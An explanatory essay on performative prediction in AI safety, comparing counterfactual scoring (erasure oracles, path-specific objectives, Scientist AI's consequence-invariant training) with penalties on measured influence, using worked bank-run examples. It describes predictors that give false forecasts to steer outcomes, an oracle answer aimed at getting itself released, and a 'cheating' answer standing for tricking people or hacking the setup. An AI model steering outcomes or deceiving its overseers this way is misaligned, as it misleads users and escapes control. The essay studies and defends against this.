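# Two ways to stop a predictor from steering its own outcome: scoring it as if it had no influence, or penalizing its measured influence

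## How a forecast can change its own outcome, and two remedies

A prediction is performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. Recession warnings, credit scores and traffic estimates can all do this because people act on them. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" does something in the world instead of only describing it (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning, which had mostly assumed that a model's predictions don't change the data.

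AI safety researchers came to the same problem through a proposal to make a powerful AI system safe by letting it only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that such a system can still affect the world through its answers. A predictor is a system whose only output is a forecast and which people train or select by how well its forecasts score. It can score well by working out what will happen. It can also push events toward something easy to forecast, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call steering. One remedy for steering is to score the forecast against what would have happened if it had had no effect. Another is to keep the ordinary score but subtract a penalty for the size of the effect.

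### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Suppose a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so puts it at the top of the page. That placement makes the visitor more likely to click on it, so the prediction helps make itself true. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect if an app announces that a road is clear and drivers switch to it until it fills up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give both examples and trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it.

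Morgenstern overstated the case, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Some forecast can stay true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast. When both are numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point, called a fixed point, the forecast equals the outcome. If the public's reaction changes abruptly, the curve can jump across the diagonal without meeting it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylized example of an epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing as soon as the forecast passes one half, and every possible forecast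 turns out wrong.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect the data. The proof uses ideas from work on forecasts that statistical tests cannot distinguish from reality. The paper also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. Since accurate forecasts always exist, the harder questions are whether a predictor has any reason to give one and how the forecast affects the world.

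A predictor that influences its outcome can seem to be getting more skilled if you look only at its accuracy. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, had 201 people play five rounds of a game with two boxes. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an "AI" had predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the player would take both. There was no AI. The program predicted "only B" in every round for one group and "both" in every round for the other. Its accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because players in the "both" group drifted toward taking both boxes. Some of that drift was probably learning, since those players found box B empty every time, but it was empty because of the prediction.

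### Why honesty pays when the forecast has no effect

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and let p be the probability that the predictor reports. The squared loss, or Brier loss, is (y − p)², and lower is better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and q(1 − q) is the penalty due to the event's own unpredictability. The second term peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and falls to zero when the event is certain or impossible. If q is fixed, the predictor cannot change q(1 − q), so its best report is p = q.

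A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true chance, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Squared loss and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The loss that developers use to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

All of this assumes that the report does not affect q. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper on the value of information, as Boeken and colleagues note, and most work on scoring rules has relied on it. If the report can change q, the predictor can improve its expected score by lowering q(1 − q), the outcome's unpredictability. A false report then scores better than an honest one whenever it reduces unpredictability by more than it adds in error.

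### The bank run

A newspaper forecasts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and the depositors read the newspaper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this example. In a simple version with a linear response, the chance of a run is 0.3 if nobody reads the forecast and 0.18 + 0.4p if people read a reported probability p. A report above 0.3 therefore makes a run more likely than if nobody had read it, and a report below 0.3 makes one less likely. A report of 0.3 leaves the chance unchanged, since 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, and it is the only report that is accurate once people have read it.

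Putting q = 0.18 + 0.4p into the formula for the expected squared loss gives 0.18 + 0.04p + 0.2p². Some values:

| Report p | Chance of a run once people read it | Cost of error | Cost of unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.1476 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.0324 | 0.2436 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.1764 | 0.2436 | 0.42 |

The honest report loses 0.21. A report of 0, which falsely rules out a run, loses only 0.18, the lowest possible loss. Reporting 0 also lowers the true chance of a run to 0.18.

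That looks benign, and many regulators would accept it. Influence can even be the purpose of a forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help those students graduate and make the forecast wrong.

But the score does not take anyone's welfare into account. Take a shakier bank, where the chance of a run is 0.7 if nobody reads the forecast and 0.42 + 0.4p if people do. The honest report of 0.7 again loses 0.21. The best report is now 1, which loses 0.18 and raises the chance of a run from 0.7 to 0.82. The score improves by exactly as much as before, although the steering now harms the bank.

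Oesterheld and colleagues use a response curve with three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest reports at these points have expected squared losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The predictor therefore scores equally well whether the bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, and worse at the middle point, where the outcome is less certain. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) explains more generally that strictly proper rules give better expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme, so a predictor with influence gains by making the world more predictable. He mentions forecasts of inflation, crime and mortality, where a more predictable outcome could be a very bad one.

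### How false the best-scoring report can be

The same problem arises well beyond the bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest report in which some other report scores better. Such situations exist even when moving the report by one point moves the true chance by less than one. They also found that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one, no honest report other than 0% or 100% scores best.

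The size of the error depends on the slope of the response, which is how far the true chance moves for each point the report moves. For squared loss and a yes-or-no event, the gap between the best-scoring report and the true chance is at most the slope times that report's distance from one half. In the bank's case, the slope is 0.4 and the best-scoring report is 0, so the gap can be at most 0.2, and it is actually 0.18.

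In their simulations with two outcomes, errors reached the largest size that the theory allows for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear responses, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. The simulations are too simple for these averages to serve as estimates for real forecasts, but they suggest that large errors don't require unusually bad luck.

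For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scoring rules that keep the best-scoring report as close to the truth as one likes, but these rules penalize the same misreport very differently depending on where it falls. With a slope of 0.4 and a tolerated error of 0.01, the penalty for a small misreport is about 110 times as large near two thirds as near one half. Halving the tolerated error raises the ratio above 12,000. They also proved that, for every rule with this kind of guarantee, the unevenness grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can push the error below a certain minimum, which for small slopes rises at least in proportion to the slope.

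Another idea is to ask for a forecast of the outcome under each action the reader might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's action, fixing the action removes the influence. But the forecasts can still influence which action the reader takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast of success. The true chances of success are 0.5 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. If the predictor reports both honestly, the decision-maker picks the first, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If the predictor instead reports 0.2 for the first, the decision-maker picks the second, the expected loss falls to about 0.19, and nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, in general, ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee correct forecasts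 in this setting. They propose scoring the predictor on an estimate of its error alone, excluding the unpredictability of the outcome, while Hudson proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

### Causal diagrams, interventions and potential outcomes

Both remedies rely on what would have happened under another forecast, or under none, which causal models make precise. A causal diagram is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the bank run, the bank's finances have an arrow to the report, because the predictor uses them, and an arrow to the run, because weak banks suffer more runs. Standard machine learning includes only these two arrows. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, add an arrow from the prediction to the outcome, here from the report to the run.

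An intervention, written do(report = p), sets the report to p by hand and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing that the report was p. Banks that receive a report of 0.8 are mostly weak, and many would have suffered runs even if no newspaper had published a report. The frequency of runs among them therefore mixes the effect of weak finances with the effect of the report. The chance of a run given do(report = 0.8) isolates the effect of the report, because under the intervention a bank's finances don't influence the report. The formula 0.18 + 0.4p gives the chance of a run under do(report = p).

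Potential outcomes are the results of such interventions for a single case. Y(p) is what would happen to this bank if people read the report p, and Y(unread) is what would happen if nobody read it. Only one of these potential outcomes occurs for any one bank on any one day. The chance that Y(unread) is a run is 0.3. A report's influence is the difference it makes compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline is "the forecast was never read", the influence on the chance of a run is 0.18 + 0.4p − 0.3, or 0.4(p − 0.3). This is −0.12 for a report of 0 and +0.28 for a report of 1.

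When the loss is added to the diagram, the report affects it by two routes. One is a direct arrow, because the loss compares the report with what happened, and this gives the predictor a reason to be accurate. The other goes from the report through the run to the loss, which gives the predictor a reason to steer the outcome.

### How a predictor could come to exploit its influence

A real forecasting system might never find that path. Ordinary training on past records treats each recorded outcome as fixed, so no training step rewards the system for changing events. Retraining on new data does not necessarily change this. Suppose the newspaper starts by publishing 0 and then replaces each report with the frequency of runs that followed it. The reports go 0, 0.18, 0.252, 0.281, and on toward the honest 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that several such procedures, which hold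 the outcome's probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, lead to honest reports.

Hudson lists ways steering could still arise. The most direct is planning, where a system compares candidate reports by the score it expects from each. If it accurately predicts how readers react, it will find that reporting 0 scores better than reporting 0.3. Developers might build in this kind of planning, or training might produce it.

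Selection can have the same effect without any planning. Suppose a firm tries out many models on banks like this one, publishes their forecasts and keeps the model with the best record. A model that always answers 0 will average a loss of 0.18, and a model that always answers 0.3 will average 0.21. The firm will keep the model that always answers 0, even though its forecast is false and nobody needs to know why it scores better. Competition between companies could have the same effect, as could training methods that work by trial and selection instead of small corrections to one model.

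Generalization is harder to reason about. A predictor may be trained only on historical events that its own reports did not affect, then used where people read its reports. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes point out that the training data do not determine how the predictor will then behave. A system that accounts for the effect of its forecast on the world fits the old records as well as one that forecasts what would happen without the forecast. They think a predictor that does not take into account any consequences of its forecasts would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. These arguments are about what could happen, and how much weight they deserve depends on how a given system is built and chosen.

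### The two remedies as formulas

The counterfactual cut scores a forecast against the outcome that would have occurred if the forecast had not affected it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a practical method for this, which they call erasure. On randomly chosen occasions, an automatic system withholds the forecast from everyone and scores it against what then happens. On all other occasions, people read the forecast and the predictor receives no score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the idea with two linked copies of the causal diagram, one for the actual world and one for a world in which no one reads the forecast, and attaches the reward to the second. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea to objectives that count only an action's effects along permitted causal paths.

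The influence penalty still scores the forecast against the real outcome, but adds a penalty that grows with the forecast's measured influence. This form comes from work on side effects in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from the task reward a weight times the deviation of the world from a baseline state. In the paper's examples, the weight should be large enough to make a robot walk around a vase, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same form to systems that choose what people see online. The method estimates how a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalizes the distance between that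 shift and one the researchers regard as safe.

For a forecast p with squared loss, writing E for the expected value, the two remedies look like this:

| | Counterfactual cut | Influence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor minimizes | E[(Y(unread) − p)²] | E[(Y(p) − p)²] + λ · d(p) |
| In the bank run | 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² | 0.18 + 0.04p + 0.2p² + λ · d(p) |
| The designer chooses | the baseline that replaces the real outcome | the baseline, the measure d and the penalty weight λ |

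Here d(p) measures the size of the influence. In the bank run, it could be the absolute change in the chance of a run, 0.4|p − 0.3|, or the square of that change. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily measured influence counts relative to predictive loss. At λ = 0, the penalized score is the ordinary squared loss.

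## The case for scoring a forecast as if it had no influence

If nobody reads the newspaper's forecast, the chance of a run on the bank is 0.3 regardless of what the forecast is. Scoring a report p against the outcome in that case gives an expected squared loss of (0.3 − p)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from the outcome's unpredictability, which the predictor can no longer change. A report of 0, which had the lowest expected loss under the ordinary score, now has an expected loss of 0.30, while the honest report of 0.3 has 0.21. At the shakier bank, the report of 1 that made a run more likely also has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7.

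Scoring a forecast as if it had no influence restores the assumption that the report does not affect the event. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the predictor then gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probabilities. This holds however strongly people react to the forecast, and for any number of outcomes.

Scoring a forecast as if it had no influence also spares designers the difficult choice of a penalty weight, because influence doesn't raise the predictor's score. They don't have to say which outcomes are good either, a hard judgment when a forecast might affect people's political opinions or tastes.

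Such a score is useful for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want forecasts that they can prove wrong by acting on them. If a forecast of a 0.7 chance of a run prompts a rescue that prevents it, the ordinary squared loss is 0.49, which penalizes the predictor for a successful warning. The counterfactual cut does not penalize it for the rescue.

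Scoring a forecast as if it had no influence is difficult because once people have read it, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Designers can withhold some forecasts to observe this outcome directly, or estimate it with a causal model. A more recent proposal doesn't require knowing that outcome and instead restricts which feedback can be used in training.

### Withholding some forecasts for real

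Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their version for an oracle, an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. Each question is a separate episode:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
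5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits, looks up the true value in a source chosen in advance, and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The reward is R = I_E · S(F, o), where a higher score S is better and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle can therefore raise its expected reward only by raising its expected score when its answer o is erased. In those cases the answer can't change F, because nobody has read it. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given an erasure. Making erasures rarer reduces every answer's expected reward by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same, but it leaves fewer scored examples to learn from.

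Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released and earn it the maximum reward. An oracle with an ordinary reward gives that answer. With erasure, the same answer earns nothing when people read it, because the episode has already ended, and when it is scored, nobody has read it, so it can't persuade anyone. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't get weaker as systems become more persuasive. But it requires a scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with and an oracle that treats each episode separately.

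The design also limits what people can ask. The question "will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if someone actually tests the treatment after an erasure, since otherwise there is nothing to score. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, or the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. But they can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores.

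In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased episodes but not on published predictions. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

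The network's answer of 6 is correct for a world in which the public never saw it, and users have to read all the oracle's answers that way. This complication doesn't show up in the bank run example because 0.3 happens to be both the chance of a run if nobody reads the report and the chance after people read a report of 0.3.

### Sequence prediction and a simulation

Many predictors learn by continuing a sequence, with no explicit reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the counterfactual design could work for them too. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that it could. The predictor receives a series of observations. After an erasure, the record includes a special symbol, e. The predictor's task is always to give the best prediction of the next observation, assuming that e is about to appear.

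This works only if, given the history and the symbol e, the next observation has the same probability whatever the erased prediction was. The resulting forecast is easy to interpret, as Armstrong notes, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it. A predictor of the real next observation has to find a forecast that stays true after publication, and users who don't understand the world well can't tell what that forecast will be. Comparing the system's predictions with and without e also gives an estimate of how much influence a forecast could have.

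Armstrong also compared several oracle designs in a simulation. Predictions ranged from −5 to 5 and were scored with squared loss. The outcome's average and spread both depended on the published prediction. Two predictions, −2 and 4, matched the average outcomes they produced. Armstrong set the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5 to represent answers that let the oracle cheat, perhaps by tricking a person or hacking the setup.

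| Design | How it chose its prediction | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner that ignores its own influence | Average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of 1,000 runs, with a loss of 16; −5 in the rest, with a loss of 9 |
| Search over 11 whole numbers | Tried each one, then repeated the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%, with a loss of 1 |
| Search over 101 values | Tried each one, then repeated the best | The cheating answer, 2.5, with a loss of 0 |
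| Counterfactual oracle | Average of past outcomes on erased turns | 1, with no avoidable error on erased turns |

Each turn, the counterfactual oracle's prediction had a one-in-ten chance of being erased, or replaced with 0 before publication. The average outcome on those turns was 1, and the oracle's estimate quickly settled at that value. But when people read a prediction of 1, the average outcome was 2.

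The ordinary learner and the counterfactual oracle used the same averaging rule, so they differed only because of the data. Averaging doesn't look for ways to cheat, so the simulation didn't test whether the counterfactual score would stop a system that does. It should, because on an erased turn the answer 2.5 affects no one and has an expected loss of (2.5 − 1)² + 1 = 3.25, compared with 1 for the honest answer.

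### Cutting only some causal paths

Erasures can be confined to the imagined world that a system uses for planning, as they are in the oracle that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes. Armstrong extended his own design in a similar way, to systems that act as well as predict. The designer picks a default action and a route of influence to ban, and the system scores every action as if the variable on the banned route had the value it would take under the default. For an oracle, the banned route is people reading the prediction.

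Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into path-specific objectives to protect what they call "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a goal for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example. The price of an asset is another, since deliberately moving it may be illegal market manipulation.

Their argument relies on a concept from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can improve its score by influencing that variable. A causal diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to the score. In the bank run, such a chain leads from the report, through the run, to the loss.

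To calculate a path-specific objective, the designer first chooses a default action, ā, such as publishing nothing. The next step is to estimate Z(ā), the value the delicate variable Z would take under that default. The system then scores each possible action a as if Z kept the value Z(ā) while a had its usual effects on everything else.

Formally, the objective is the effect on the total score of taking action a instead of ā, counting only effects that travel along a chosen set of arrows. If the system will act again later, the designer also assumes a policy for those later actions. Proposition 1 covers the case where the chosen set leaves out every arrow by which the system's actions could reach Z, including indirect routes through the rest of the world. Writing U for the total score, the objective is then

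U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so maximizing the objective means maximizing the ordinary score with Z replaced by its default value. The proposition also rules out any remaining instrumental control incentive over Z, because with those arrows gone, no path leads from the action to Z, so none can lead through Z to the score. Training on this objective produces a system that is optimal for the diagram without those arrows, so we should look for its incentives in that diagram.

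In the bank run, let Z be whether the run happens, and let the default be that nobody reads the forecast. The objective is then to minimize E[(Y(unread) − p)²], which is the counterfactual cut described earlier. This still rewards accuracy, but the predictor can't improve its score by changing the outcome.

A path-specific objective can also leave some influence in place, because it removes the incentive only on the paths that the designer cuts. Suppose the bank's response of 0.4(p − 0.3) has two parts. Frightened depositors add 0.6(p − 0.3) to the chance of a run, and the bank subtracts 0.2(p − 0.3) by raising cash when the forecast is bad. If the designer treats only the depositors' fears as delicate, the predictor is scored as if the chance of a run were 0.3 − 0.2(p − 0.3), and its best report is about 0.33. It overstates the risk slightly because that prompts the bank to raise more cash,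 which makes the outcome more predictable.

### Choosing what replaces the delicate variable

Someone still has to estimate the value of Z under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways, which look like this if Z is depositors' confidence in the bank:

| Replacement | How it works | When it suits | For depositors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how Z would develop under a trusted default policy | The designer can simulate the whole system well | Model confidence if the newspaper published nothing |
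| State baseline | Apply a rule for how Z usually changes from its previous value | The designer knows how Z tends to develop | Let confidence follow its usual trend |
| Fixed state | Keep Z at its recorded starting value | Z changes little over the period | Use today's confidence |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In every case, the replacement must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back. Several earlier proposals are special cases of this approach. For example, one way to stop a recommender from manipulating its users' tastes is to learn a model of those tastes, freeze it, and use it for all later rewards. This amounts to using a fixed state.

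Farquhar and colleagues credit an earlier version to Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Taylor credited the original idea to Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher. She wanted an AI system to maximize its reward while ignoring any effect it had through a particular channel, such as the program that calculates the reward. In her formula, one action determines the ignored variable, and a second action, chosen separately, determines everything else. Both actions come from the system's own policy, which is optimal if it is the best response to the value of the ignored variable that the policy itself produces. The formula has no outside default, so solving it means finding a fixed point. One always exists, although it may require choosing between actions at random.

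A comment on Taylor's post describes a problem with this. A fair coin determines whether someone will press a button, and the system sees the coin before it acts. It should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if not. But the formula samples the button press independently of the coin the system saw, so the system ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more. A forecaster built this way might ignore useful evidence as well as its own influence. Farquhar and colleagues' definition calculates the default value of Z under the same chance events as the actual value, which preserves the connection between the coin and the button.

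### Removing consequences from training

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of steering with the example of a Brazilian footballer at the World Cup, who can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that their training method would give a predictor no incentive to steer outcomes in this way.

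This approach trains the predictor toward a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The central rule is that nothing in training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The rule covers the training objective, each update and the choice among saved versions of the model. It would forbid a firm from publishing many models' forecasts and keeping the model with the best record. Outcomes that follow a released forecast may enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

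Bengio and colleagues call the formal version consequence-invariance. Let σ be any relabeling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every event's probability under the starting assumptions, and let σQ be the predictor Q with its questions relabeled by σ. Consequence-invariant training must give Q and σQ the same loss, J(σQ) = J(Q), and must be exactly as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

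Suppose two predictors are equally accurate and the starting assumptions treat events A and B alike, but releasing the first predictor makes A more likely and releasing the second makes B more likely. If an objective favored the first predictor because of A, swapping the labels A and B would make it favor the second. An invariant objective keeps the same preference when the labels are swapped, so it can't favor the first predictor because of A.

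In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step right or left each turn. If the published forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of a move to the right equals the forecast, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the counter toward +5 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and still be perfectly calibrated. Swapping left and right is a valid relabeling here, so an invariant predictor that pushes the counter right at −3 must push it left equally hard at +3. It therefore can't steer toward +5 from both sides. It can still steer the counter toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

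So the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They also call invariance a strong requirement that is hard to check from a system's behavior. It applies only to the training process and its objective, not to the predictor itself, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

### Forecasts that account for their own release

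In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on Armstrong and O'Rourke's work, but they ask how likely the event would be if the system gave the answer q, for different values of q, rather than scoring forecasts against a world in which nobody reads them. For the bank, a well-trained predictor would give the whole line 0.18 + 0.4q, while an erasure oracle gives only 0.3, the probability if nobody reads the forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem.

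One objection is that a system that accounts for its own influence may find no fixed point, or several. Bengio and colleagues respond by separating the predictor from the "scaffold", the ordinary code that decides what to release. For any given q, the predictor's question has one correct answer based on the data. The scaffold then looks for a fixed point, a value of q that matches the predictor's answer for it (0.3 for the bank).

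If several values qualify, the scaffold chooses among these self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit, so the choice is no longer hidden inside a trained network. One such rule is to prefer the value with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If no value qualifies, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. Before releasing an answer, it also compares the predicted chance of harm with and without the release, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise that chance by a set amount or more.

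Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, agrees with Bengio and colleagues that a forecast should take its readers into account. People consult a forecast in order to act on it, so it is false to assume that nobody will read it. But Heitzig thinks that a system steers the outcome when it chooses among self-fulfilling answers. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. Whichever one the system reports will help decide the company's future on grounds that she never supplied. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead. It is the smallest set that contains exactly the chances that could result when readers adopt all or part of it, so a fixed rule determines the answer and leaves the system no choice.

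### The 2026 safety case

Consequence-invariance removes any direct reward for steering, but training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They prove that

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

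R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar losses.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severely harming many healthy users might take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also argue that C should be small because training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors.

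The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that C is finite, so the safety case depends on the sizes of C and R, neither of which can be calculated in practice. The number 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is a poor guide to R, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause, and one bad generalization about vulnerable users could produce thousands of errors at once. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim. Their argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or groups of interacting predictors.

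### Where the three versions differ

All three versions are meant to stop a predictor from improving its training score by changing the world, but they can give different forecasts. For the company that makes 6 if nobody reads the forecast, an erasure oracle gives 6, and so does a path-specific objective that cuts the public's reaction and takes silence as the default. Scientist AI would give 10.5, because its scaffold searches for a forecast that stays true after release. It allows for influence in the forecast but keeps it out of the feedback, so it does not apply a counterfactual cut by the definition used here.

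The three methods also have different requirements. The erasure oracle needs forecasts that stay hidden, and it learns from what happens when they do, which makes it the easiest of the three to check. A path-specific objective lets people read every forecast, but it relies on a causal model of what would have happened if they hadn't, which experiments alone usually can't supply. Consequence-invariant training needs control over the whole training process, including informal decisions about which model to keep.

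The claim that nobody has to decide how much influence is acceptable holds best for the erasure oracle. With a path-specific objective, someone has to decide which influence counts. Scientist AI needs no such decision during training, but its scaffold measures how much more likely harm would be after each release than if nothing were released. Someone has to set a limit on that increase.

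## The case for penalizing measured influence

With the counterfactual cut, a predictor has no reason to change the outcome, but it isn't penalized for any change it causes. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, publishing a prediction of 6 raised a company's profit by 1.8. An influence penalty would lower the predictor's score for causing that change.

The main argument for the penalty is that it limits influence itself, not only the motive for it. Depositors who lose money in a bank run are no better off if the forecast that started it was honest. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems. Other researchers had proposed removing a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users, for example by having it consider only its next recommendation. Carroll and colleagues reply that such systems can still change people in systematically undesirable ways, as the short-sighted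 recommender in their simulations did.

A penalty can also cover side effects that nobody thought to list. A path-specific objective protects the variables that a designer marks as delicate. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a general measure of disruption because listing every possible harm takes a lot of work, and they doubted that listing would scale to more complex environments.

Adding a penalty to an existing system is simple in principle. The newspaper can keep publishing every forecast and scoring it against what happens, as long as it can estimate each forecast's influence.

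A penalty also lets designers accept a little influence in return for a large gain. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much people wanted one.

The same trade is possible for forecasts. In the company example, publishing a prediction p leads to a profit of 4.2 + 0.6p. The self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5 is exactly right, but it moves the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual prediction of 6 moves the profit by only 1.8, but is wrong by 1.8. If the designer uses squared loss and adds a penalty of 1 for each unit of movement, the best prediction is about 8.6. The company then makes about 9.4, so the prediction is off by 0.75 and moves the profit by about 3.4. A designer who worries more about influence can increase the penalty.

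### What the designer has to choose

A penalty has four parts: the variable it watches, the baseline, the distance between the baseline and what happened, and the weight λ.

The choice of variable determines what counts as influence. If the newspaper's penalty covers only runs on the bank in the forecast, the newspaper receives no penalty for a report that frightens another bank's customers.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured influence. Suppose the chance of a bank run was 0.2 last month and bad loans have since raised it to 0.3. The newspaper now publishes a report of 0, which lowers the chance to 0.18.

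| Baseline | Chance of a run under the baseline | Influence of a report of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: last month's conditions | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Inaction: nobody reads a forecast | 0.30 | −0.12 |
| Trusted policy: always print the long-run frequency of runs, 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.10 |

If the starting state is the baseline, the false report of 0 receives almost no penalty, but an honest report of 0.3, which changes nothing, is penalized for the whole increase of 0.1 that the bad loans caused.

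Distance can be measured case by case or between distributions. If a set of forecasts starts runs at ten banks and prevents runs at ten similar banks, the total number of runs stays the same, so comparing totals gives an influence of zero. But comparing case by case counts twenty banks whose outcomes changed.

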